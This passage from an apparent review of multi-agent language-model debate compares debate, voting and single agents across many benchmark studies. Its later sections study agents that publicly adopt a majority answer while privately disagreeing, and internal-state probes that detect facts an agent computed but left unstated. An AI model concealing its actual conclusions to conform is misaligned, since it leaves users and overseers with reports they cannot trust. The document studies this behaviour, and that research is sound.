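Choi and colleagues first checked every answer against the answer key and stopped agents from changing correct answers, which no real system could do. Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. This shows how much accuracy is lost when agents abandon correct answers or never adopt them, but it is weak evidence for debate, because anyone with the answer key could also pick out the correct answers from a set of independent attempts.

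The majority answer then stood in for the answer key in two versions of the debate. In one version, an agent that agreed with the majority kept its answer. In the other, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer. Both versions improved on ordinary debate, probably because they made it behave more like a vote, but they reached about 76% at best, slightly below the vote.

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method meant to protect minority answers, called Diversity-Aware Retention. After each round, a separate model reads all the answers and selects those that differ most from each other and from the majority. The program passes on only the selected messages, word for word. Agents also see the previous majority answer and an uncertainty score for each of the other agents. In one example, two agents answered an arithmetic question with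 117 and one with 124, which was correct. The agents kept the wrong majority answer in ordinary debate but settled on 124 with Diversity-Aware Retention.

They tested four small models on six of the seven tasks that Choi and colleagues had used, with four agents and three repeated runs:

| Average accuracy (%) | Vote, full-layout test | Filtered debate, full | Vote, sparse-layout test | Filtered debate, sparse |
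|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 55.9 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 71.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 |

Filtered debate scored higher than a simple vote in all eight comparisons, usually by one to three points. On single tasks, the spread between runs is often as large as the gain. Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.7% on arithmetic with filtered debate (standard deviation 6.0 points) and 73.0% with a vote (4.3). Some differences are clearer, such as Llama's on CommonsenseQA, where it scored 70.8% with filtered debate (standard deviation 0.2) and 65.5% with a vote (1.6). But on HH-RLHF, Falcon scored higher with a vote, at 54.3% against 49.6% with filtered debate.

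The voting scores are a reason for caution. Agents don't communicate before a vote, so the layout should make no difference, but on GSM8K the vote among Qwen2.5-1.5B agents scored 49.4% in the full-layout test and 60.4% in the sparse one. This 11-point gap is larger than most of the gains from filtering. Nguyen and colleagues also report the better of two debate rounds, which gives debate two chances to score well. The debate also used more computation than the vote.

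It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from preserving disagreement. When the filter kept the most similar answers instead, Qwen2.5-3B scored 73.0% on arithmetic, far above ordinary debate's 46.3% and not clearly below the full method's 79.7%. With four agents, the filter usually removed about one message or none.

Zhu and colleagues combined two other changes. They sampled ten first answers and started the debate from five that were as different as possible, which raised the chance that at least one of the five was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained the agents to state a confidence score from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right, and to take other agents' scores into account. In their extension of the counting model, confident answers add more to the counts, so expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round if confident answers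 are more often right.

With both changes, debate beat the vote on all six benchmarks for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Training that rewarded only correct answers, without the confidence scores, nearly always gave lower accuracy. These results are some of the better evidence that debate can be made to beat a vote. The comparison was not equal, though, because the debate began with ten candidate answers and continued for several rounds, and Zhu and colleagues report no vote over all ten.

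### Panels of different models

Using different models in a debate seems a natural way to make it useful, since they should make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three models each. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question, and the researchers compared the result with a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models.

Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). A second sample of questions gave a similar result. Debate did better than the vote in only 83 of 320 comparisons, although many of the others were ties. Teams of four models, with one model used twice, did about as well with debate as with a vote.

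The mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform panels. Some teams of weak or middling models also beat their own best member by ten points or more, but this happened more often with a simple vote than with debate. Most of the benefit came from having different models vote, and the discussion added nothing further.

A team's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. *M3MAD-Bench* similarly found that panels mixing models of similar size mostly scored between the worst and best uniform panels, and only occasionally beat the best. A mixed panel is therefore not an obvious improvement for someone who already knows which model is strongest.

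Assigning different personas to copies of one model was worse still. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA compared with debate without personas. More varied personas recovered part of the loss. The loss seems to come from playing a role at all, at least for small models. It was smaller for more capable models.

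Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Long transcripts sometimes left a model no room to answer, and the scoring program marked the missing answer as wrong. In one comparison among uniform panels, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points before they fixed this and by 0.06 afterwards. Their results for mixed panels include the correction, so the fault doesn't explain the vote's lead there.

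### Voting after a discussion, or talking until everyone agrees

The rule for reaching a final answer matters too. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of voting with three kinds of consensus, which required more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents to agree. The agents voted after three rounds of discussion, so the study did not test a vote without debate. Each panel had three agents with expert personas, all running on Llama 3 8B.

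| Average score (%) | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (several reasoning steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better on knowledge questions, by an average of 2.8 points, and that voting works better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2. They suggest that consensus makes agents check each other's facts, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. However, there was almost no difference on StrategyQA, and the large gap on MuSR appeared with a small model that had trouble following the prompt under consensus. The gap disappeared with the larger Llama 3 70B, which didn't have this problem.

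The voting averages leave out approval voting, in which an agent can support as many answers as it likes. Agents often approved every answer, and 59% of the debates that used approval voting ended without a decision.

On StrategyQA, Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the discussion length from one round to ten. Accuracy fell slightly with more rounds, apart from an unexplained jump at round ten, and rose slightly with more agents. Limiting communication improved accuracy the most. When agents wrote their first answers independently, accuracy rose by 3.3 points over the usual procedure, in which one agent drafts and the others respond. When they also saw only each other's previous solutions, with no discussion, the gain was 7.4 points.

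Under a consensus rule, agreement counts as evidence that an answer is right, but discussion makes that evidence less reliable. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, five agents were unanimous and wrong on six questions (2.4%) when they answered independently and on 41 (16.4%) after debate. An interface that showed users only that all five agents agreed would have made these wrong answers look reliable.

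## Debate compared with one agent given the same budget

Several studies from 2026 compared debate with agents that revise alone or with a single agent given the whole panel's budget. Most of their results count against debate.

### Revising with others, with noise and alone

*The Cost of Consensus* describes tests with teams of ten agents, all running on the same small open model. Each agent answered once, revised its answer twice and then voted. The teams differed in what the agents read before each revision. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, confidence scores and short explanations. In the noise condition, it read explanations that agents had written for unrelated questions. In the third condition, it saw only its own previous answer, so the ten agents corrected themselves and voted without any exchange between them.

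The noise condition, like the irrelevant messages in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's control, shows whether debate does more than lengthen the prompt.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with large, unusual ones, and from MMLU-Hard, which draws questions from five difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems. Every other test used 100 questions, and the researchers ran each test three times. The p-values compare debate with the better of the other two conditions.

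| Test and model | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Noise (%) | Alone (%) | Tokens, debate / alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 / 5,396 | < 0.001 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 / 10,707 | < 0.001 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 / 5,335 | 0.155 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 / 6,170 | < 0.001 |
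| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 / 12,831 | 0.002 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 / 7,009 | 0.131 |

Agents that revised alone scored higher than debating agents in all six tests, and the noise condition scored higher than debate in five. The differences for Llama are not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, so a smaller budget can't explain its lower scores. Agents used most of the extra tokens for reading. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents wrote about as much in debate as when revising alone, but they read 15,812 tokens per problem in debate, compared with 3,060 alone.

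Du and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when debate beat agents that revised alone and then voted. One possible reason is that the newer study passed on at most 140 tokens of each explanation, which may have cut off useful reasoning. The newer study's result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's text is. With Qwen on MMLU-Hard, debate trailed by six points at a temperature of 0.4 but led by 1.7 points at 0.7, a lead that was not statistically significant.

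The large gains from revising on GSM-Hard may come partly from agents having more room to work, since the first prompt limited them to four lines and the revision prompt had no such limit. Qwen rose from 25.6% to 61.0% without any exchange between agents. The vote explains only part of this rise, because at least one of the ten first answers was right on just 39.7% of problems.

### Right answers lost and wrong answers recovered

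The study also tracked how often agents in a debate gave up a right answer, and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the right one. These are the rates for the last round:

| Model | GSM-Hard: right answers lost | GSM-Hard: wrong answers recovered | MMLU-Hard: right answers lost | MMLU-Hard: wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
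| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, debate did worse than revising alone, even though the recovery rate (18.9%) was higher than the loss rate (12.9%). *The Cost of Consensus* attributes this to the vote producing wrong answers although the agents had improved on balance. But the two rates apply to different numbers of agents, since only agents with a right answer can lose one. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, gains and losses balance at an accuracy of 18.9 / (18.9 + 12.9), or 59.4%. Qwen's agents were 59.9% accurate, so gains and losses roughly cancelled out even before the vote.

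Ministral's losses on GSM-Hard were much larger. In 100 of its 300 trials, the team answered correctly when its agents revised alone but incorrectly when they debated. At least one agent had started with the right answer in 96 of those debates, and most of the team had in 56. Noise also lowered Ministral's score, though by less than debate did, which suggests that the model performs worse with any additional text.

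Debate also made the teams look more certain. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of Qwen's agents ended up on their team's most common answer, compared with 81.7% when they revised alone. On GSM-Hard, agreement reached 96.5% with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, but debate scored 58.6% against 63.0% for revising alone. No team there changed its answer in the last round, which fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that most corrections happen in the first exchange.

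Mixing models in a debate usually didn't help. Across two pairs of models and two benchmarks, debate beat revising alone only once, when Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard while revising alone scored 50.0%. That result comes from a single run, but the score was far above what either model achieved by debating with copies of itself.

Another test gave one agent ten times the usual output limit and told it to check its work. On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen agent scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. Ministral and Llama also did better alone than in debate on this benchmark. On GSM-Hard, however, the single Qwen agent scored 43.5%, about 15 points below debate. It stopped after 630 tokens, so the test didn't measure what one agent could do with the panel's full budget.

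### One thinking budget, five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to equalise the budget directly. They limited thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and did not count prompts or final answers. A single agent could use the whole allowance, while the agents in a team had to share it.

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to connect several facts. A simple example would be asking where the director of a certain film was born. They used only the MuSiQue questions that need four steps.

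The five teams divided the work differently:

- In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, and each agent passed its result to the next.
- In the subtask team, agents worked on separate parts at the same time.
- In the roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all worked on the whole question.
- In the debate team, two agents answered, read each other's answers and wrote improved ones.
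- In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge model chose among them.

The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks:

| System | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.9% | 38.7% |
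| Subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 39.9% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average at budgets of 500 tokens or more. Debate was the best multi-agent method at every budget except the largest, where it was only 0.6 points behind the single agent. Each debater saw only the other's final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

Tran and Kiela set aside the 100-token results because the models barely reason with so few tokens. The limit is also only a guide for Gemini models, which sometimes exceed it. Under the 100-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro's debaters used about 310 thinking tokens by the service's count, while the single agent used 84.

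Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model scored 41.7% alone and 36.0% in debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in debate at all six budgets there, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% alone at 5,000 tokens. This is an exception to Tran and Kiela's conclusion that a single agent is best or statistically tied at all but the lowest budget. However, Gemini's debaters wrote over four times as much visible reasoning as the single agent. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

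The single agent and the debaters had the same token limit but used different amounts of it. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, the single agent stopped after an average of 1,307 and scored 26.3%, while the debaters used 4,061 and scored 24.0%.

Debate also did best in another equal-budget study, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). It measured computation by estimated running time, including the time a chip needs to load the model's weights from memory. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3% with one answer, 68.7% with a vote among ten and 70.0% when four agents debated for two rounds. One agent refining its own answer did worse than a single answer. Debate's lead over the vote is only 13 questions, and both scores are the best of several settings tried on the same questions. The much larger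 gap between debate and self-refinement is harder to attribute to chance or the choice of settings.

### Does each handoff lose information?

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let C be everything a single agent has in its context, M the messages that a team produces from C, and Y the correct answer. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

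I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. To see why, suppose the last agent in a team reads only the messages and answers correctly 70% of the time. An agent with the full context could write the same messages, ignore everything else and answer from them in the same way, so it could also be right 70% of the time. It might do better by using details the messages left out.

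The argument compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, so it assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly, which real models do not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all see the same evidence, but points out that the result doesn't establish whether debate or independent answers will do better for the same number of tokens. Messages between agents can help even when they add no information, just as a worked solution to an arithmetic problem can help a model that would otherwise have made a mistake.

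Debate can do much worse than a single agent when the debaters start with different information. In a test with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided clues among five agents. The debating agents were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and used 23,604 tokens. A single agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. Every agent mentioned all its private clues in only 6% of the debates, so the team rarely had all the information the single agent had.

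### When the reasoning text is damaged

If Tran and Kiela's argument is right, teams should become more competitive with a single agent as that agent makes worse use of its context. They tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue. The model wrote its reasoning, a program damaged that text but not the question, and the model then answered from the damaged version.

The single agent scored 26.0% with undamaged reasoning, and the sequential team scored 22.9%. Replacing 70% of the reasoning tokens with random ones lowered the single agent's score to 20.0% and the team's to 22.5%. The team also led, 23.1% to 22.0%, when 70% of the words were masked. The single agent stayed ahead when 70% of the words were deleted or up to 30 irrelevant sentences were inserted.

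The sequential team won mainly because its performance dropped so little. Its agents also pass written results to each other, and if those results were undamaged, later agents had something reliable to work from. These tests support the idea that handoffs can protect against damaged reasoning, but random word replacement is an unusual kind of damage. The tests also provide little evidence about debate, because Tran and Kiela ran them only with the sequential team.

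### Predicting which questions need a debate

Even if debate does not help on average, it could be worth using on some questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested whether a system can identify those questions in advance. They compared three methods, each limited to 960 generated tokens: a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator.

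On 300 MuSiQue questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.7% with one answer, 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate. Ministral 3 8B scored 48.3%, 49.0% and 47.0% respectively. Always choosing the best method for each question could have raised the scores to 57.7% for Llama and 62.7% for Ministral, about 14 points above the best single method. On 150 GSM8K problems, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 81.3% with one answer. Each debater had 192 tokens for its opening answer, which may be too few for a multi-step calculation.

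The obvious warning sign is disagreement among the three voters. This table shows how debate changed the vote's result on MuSiQue:

| Model and first three answers | Questions | Vote right | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all the same | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 |
| Llama, two the same | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 |
| Llama, all different | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 |
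| Ministral, all the same | 98 | 74% | 5 | 8 |
| Ministral, two the same | 109 | 52% | 8 | 16 |
| Ministral, all different | 93 | 19% | 14 | 9 |

With Llama, debate rarely did harm when all three answers differed. But on 31 of the 47 questions where debate helped, at least two answers had agreed, so debating only when all three differed would have missed most of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement can be used to tell when debate is safe, but not which questions need it.

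Even the safety finding is weaker than it looks, because a vote among three different answers is seldom right and debate therefore has few correct results to overturn. Llama's vote was right on about 12 such questions, and debate overturned two of them. Ministral's vote was right on about 18, and debate overturned nine, a much higher share than when its voters all agreed.

A rule that starts a debate only when all three answers differ scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral. It beat the best single method by 1.3 and 1.7 points, but neither gain is statistically significant. When Llama's answers were unanimous, Hu and colleagues also tried asking it for one reason the answer might be wrong and whether to change it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. They note that the prompt's wording may have caused this, but the test still couldn't show which answers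 needed a debate.

### Debate inside a single model

Reasoning models may already do some of what outside debaters are supposed to do. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning traces, the text that such models write before answering. They collected traces for 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary chat models.

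Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the traces and counted places where the text posed and answered a question, changed perspective, contradicted an earlier idea or reconciled two views. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself by writing "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model, did not correct itself and got the answer wrong. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's traces were 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include a question and its answer, and 21.3 points more likely to include a change of perspective.

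Gemini also estimated how many distinct voices each trace contained, described their personalities and expertise, and assigned every word to one of them. It found five voices in the chemistry trace, including a sceptical checker. To test the method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and it assigned 82% of words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that Gemini can separate real speakers, but not that a trace by one model contains separate speakers.

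In the next experiment, Kim and colleagues changed the model's internal activity. They used a tool that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They chose one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They then strengthened it while a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

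Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model asked more questions and changed perspective more often, but it also checked its results against the target far more. Noticing a failed attempt and trying again helps in Countdown, so the feature may work mainly by prompting the model to check. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features helped much less, raising accuracy by about four points more than strengthening unrelated features did.

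Training experiments gave similar results. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for correct answers and proper formatting, it began to write questions and objections to its own reasoning. Models first trained on written dialogues also learned Countdown faster than models first trained on monologues. After 40 training steps, the Qwen model trained on dialogues scored about 38%, compared with about 28% for the one trained on monologues.

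One agent writes the whole trace, and every "voice" can read everything before it, so unlike in the usual multi-agent debate, there are no independent first answers and no vote. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. The simpler reading is that the model has learned to check and revise its work in language that resembles conversation. James Evans, a co-author of the study, has called for showing users such internal debates.

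If a reasoning model already raises objections to its own answer, other debaters may add little. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, but *The Cost of Consensus* includes a small experiment with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Its agents changed only 2% to 6% of their answers in each round of debate, far fewer than agents using ordinary chat models. Debate scored 72.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 73.6% for revising alone. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90.0% and revising alone 87.0%, a difference of three questions in 100.

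## Agents that disagree but do not say so

In many of the tests described so far, debate lost accuracy because agents gave up right answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, examined when agents do this. They assembled ten panels of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They then compared a vote over the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, averaging five runs of 100 questions. The table shows five of the panels, with accuracy before and after debate:

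| Panel | CommonsenseQA (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

All ten panels did worse on CommonsenseQA after debating, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Three improved on MMLU and six on GSM8K. Standard errors reach almost four points, so the consistent direction on CommonsenseQA is stronger evidence than any single figure. CommonsenseQA alone can't explain the losses, because Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents improved slightly after debating questions from it.

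An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Overall, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, partly because a panel that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. But the three Mistral agents started out mostly wrong on CommonsenseQA, and their accuracy still fell by five points.

Wynn and colleagues also tested a prompt that offered agents a payoff for each right answer and told them to maximise their payoff. They tried this because people give less partisan answers to factual questions when researchers pay them for being correct. The agents gave up right answers about as often as they did without the incentive, and in many cases more often.

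These counts cover only what agents stated, so they don't distinguish agents that were persuaded from agents that still disagreed but didn't say so. Psychologists draw the same distinction for people. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, actors unanimously gave a wrong answer, and participants often went along with the group but privately kept their own answer.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports a similar gap in groups of agents, with conformity rates of 64% to 94% across eight models and 100 scenarios. According to Ni and Zou, the study assigned the agents private opinions that opposed a group norm. It therefore shows that agents will hide an opinion that came from their prompt, but it is weaker evidence that they will hide conclusions they reach themselves.

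### How silence protects a wrong majority

Mansuri and colleagues wanted to explain why discussion rescues some teams from a wrong majority and not others. Their mathematical model reduces a discussion to two possible answers, one right and one wrong. In each round, an agent has a private answer, sees the other agents' latest statements and makes a statement of its own. Three rates determine the outcome:

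- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent states the majority's answer when its private answer differs.
- The internalization rate, a, is how often an agent that has done this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- The net correction rate, γ, applies to agents that state their own answer. It is the rate at which disagreement moves agents from wrong to right, minus the rate at which it moves them from right to wrong.

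The hardest case is a team in which almost everyone is wrong. Suppose that 10 agents out of 1,000 privately have the right answer. Three of the ten (c = 0.3) state the majority's wrong answer, and half of those (a = 0.5) adopt it, so the team loses 1.5 right answers on average. The other seven state the right answer. If 20% of them then switch to the wrong one, the team loses another 1.4. If each of the seven statements also persuades 0.8 wrong agents on average, the team gains 5.6. The net correction rate is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, per agent that states the right answer.

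After one round, 10 − 1.5 − 1.4 + 5.6 = 12.7 agents have the right answer, so the correct minority has grown to 1.27 times its original size. With c = 0.7, seven agents withhold and three speak up. Then 10 − 3.5 − 0.6 + 2.4 = 8.3 agents have the right answer, and the minority shrinks to 0.83 times its original size.

The general growth factor is:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is greater than 1, which means that (1 − c)γ must be greater than ca. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

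c* = γ / (γ + a)

For a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. Below that rate, a few right agents can gradually persuade the rest, but above it their number falls to zero and discussion cannot correct the team's answer.

The growth factor simplifies the timing. In the full model, agents read each other's statements one round later, so the minority changes more slowly, by factors of about 1.18 and 0.87 in the two examples, but the critical rate stays the same.

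Withholding disagreement does lasting harm only if agents also internalize the answer they go along with. If a is zero, c* is 1, because agents that go along in public keep the right answer in private and may state it later. If γ is zero, as in Choi and colleagues' martingale result, c* is also zero, and speaking up doesn't help because corrections and new errors cancel out. A team that already agrees on the right answer is safe at any withholding rate as long as γ is positive.

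### A hiring panel with private notes

To estimate these rates for real models, Mansuri and colleagues had five agents act as a hiring panel and choose between two candidates. Each piece of information was a positive finding about one candidate, and the candidate with more findings in total was the right choice. All agents read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger.

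Each agent also has private notes. Most agents' notes contain two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so these agents count four findings to three in favour of the weaker candidate. An informed agent's notes contain four findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it counts five to four in favour of the stronger. The agents' combined notes always favour the stronger candidate. The researchers included between zero and three informed agents, which set how many agents started with the right answer.

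The panel then had three rounds of discussion. In each round, an agent published a recommendation and could disclose one of its notes. The researchers asked for the agent's private answer in a separate request, because a model that has just committed to a public answer tends to give a matching private one.

The experiment used nine models. GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B answer directly, while the other seven reason first: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Ling 3.0 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model ran under three conditions. In one, the prompt asked for honesty and included the line "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." In another, the prompt had no added instruction. In the third, the prompt told agents to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and said that cohesion would count in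 their evaluation.

Agents withheld disagreement most often under the cohesion instruction and least often under the honesty instruction. The gain from discussion is the accuracy of the final majority minus the accuracy of a vote taken before the discussion. This gain shrank as a team's withholding rate rose relative to its own c*. The reasoning models withheld disagreement less often than the others, but their high internalization rates lowered their c*. Their withholding rates therefore still exceeded c* under all three instructions, including the honesty instruction.

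A pattern across settings doesn't show that withholding disagreement caused the smaller gains, so Mansuri and colleagues recorded their predictions and then set c directly for four models. When a program replaced every public answer with the majority's (c = 1), the gain almost disappeared. When it published each agent's private answer instead (c = 0), the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so there was almost no hidden disagreement to publish.

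This result also shows a weakness in the measure of withholding, which compares an agent's statement with its private answer from the round before. An agent that has since changed its mind because of new evidence also counts as withholding. With the reasoning models, the agent's private answer had also moved to the majority's side in most of the rounds counted as withholding. Private answers that still contradicted the agent's statement appeared mainly with GPT-4o-mini and under the cohesion instruction.

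### Why switching reasoning off helped

Mansuri and colleagues repeated the hiring task with reasoning switched off in five models and set to its lowest level in Gemini. Withholding showed no consistent change, but internalization generally fell, and net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six models. Agents that privately kept their own answer could still correct the group later.

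Reasoning models also tended to disclose notes that supported their own recommendation and keep the others private. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, more often disclosed enough for the panel to work out the right answer. It used shared evidence less well than the reasoning models did, but it still gained more from discussion.

In some of the cases the study counts as internalization, the agent may have correctly tallied the findings it had seen. If the four uninformed agents each disclose their one note in favour of the weaker candidate, an informed agent sees eight findings for that candidate and five for the stronger one. A careful reasoner should then switch, even though the full set of notes would show that its original choice was right. The error in such a case comes from which evidence the panel shares, rather than from deference to the majority.

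The result also doesn't justify switching reasoning off in general. The hiring task fixes how many agents start out right, so reasoning can't improve their first answers. On ordinary questions it often does, and that benefit could easily exceed any gain from a better discussion.

Three other benchmarks gave the model mixed support. In HiddenBench, each private clue rules out one wrong option. In MedEInst, the shared case description points to the wrong diagnosis and only some agents have the decisive finding. On both, gains shrank as withholding rose above c*. On MuSiQue, where the researchers split the supporting paragraphs among agents, the relationship between withholding and gains was unclear. The estimated net correction rate was negative in every MuSiQue setting, so the model predicted no recoveries, yet discussion improved accuracy.

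Agents withheld disagreement least often on HiddenBench and most often on MedEInst. Mansuri and colleagues link this to how strongly a single clue can count against the majority's answer. An agent has a clear reason to object when its clue rules out an option, but most clues in MedEInst are inconclusive.

Two gaps limit what c* can predict. Teams with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted because agents shared private evidence, which the model does not include. The model also assumes that agents reconsider more often when they see more disagreement, but when the researchers shuffled the amount of disagreement in the logs, the data supported this assumption in only a minority of settings. So c* is more useful for ranking teams than for forecasting how often a team will succeed. The hiring panels also exchanged only recommendations and notes, not free-form arguments,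 so the measured rates may not apply to the debates in earlier studies.

### Reading an unstated fact from inside the model

Ni and Zou looked inside the model instead of relying on a private answer, which the model still writes in reply to a prompt. To answer their question about the Sagrada Família, a model has to work out that the church is in Spain, which nobody mentions, and then that Spain's capital is Madrid. If an agent gives the scripted peers' answer, Rome, while Spain is still detectable inside the model, it has computed a step towards Madrid, the answer it gave up.

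A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The model converts the last layer's list into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's list to see which tokens score highest at that stage. Ni and Zou used a refined version called the Jacobian lens, which first adjusts for the average effect of the later layers.

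They tested whether the unstated fact ranked among the top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, as the agent's second answer began. The score is how often it did, minus how often an unrelated place that did not appear in the conversation ranked that high. A score of 1 would mean that the unstated fact was always in the top 100 and the unrelated place never was, and 0 would mean that both were there equally often.

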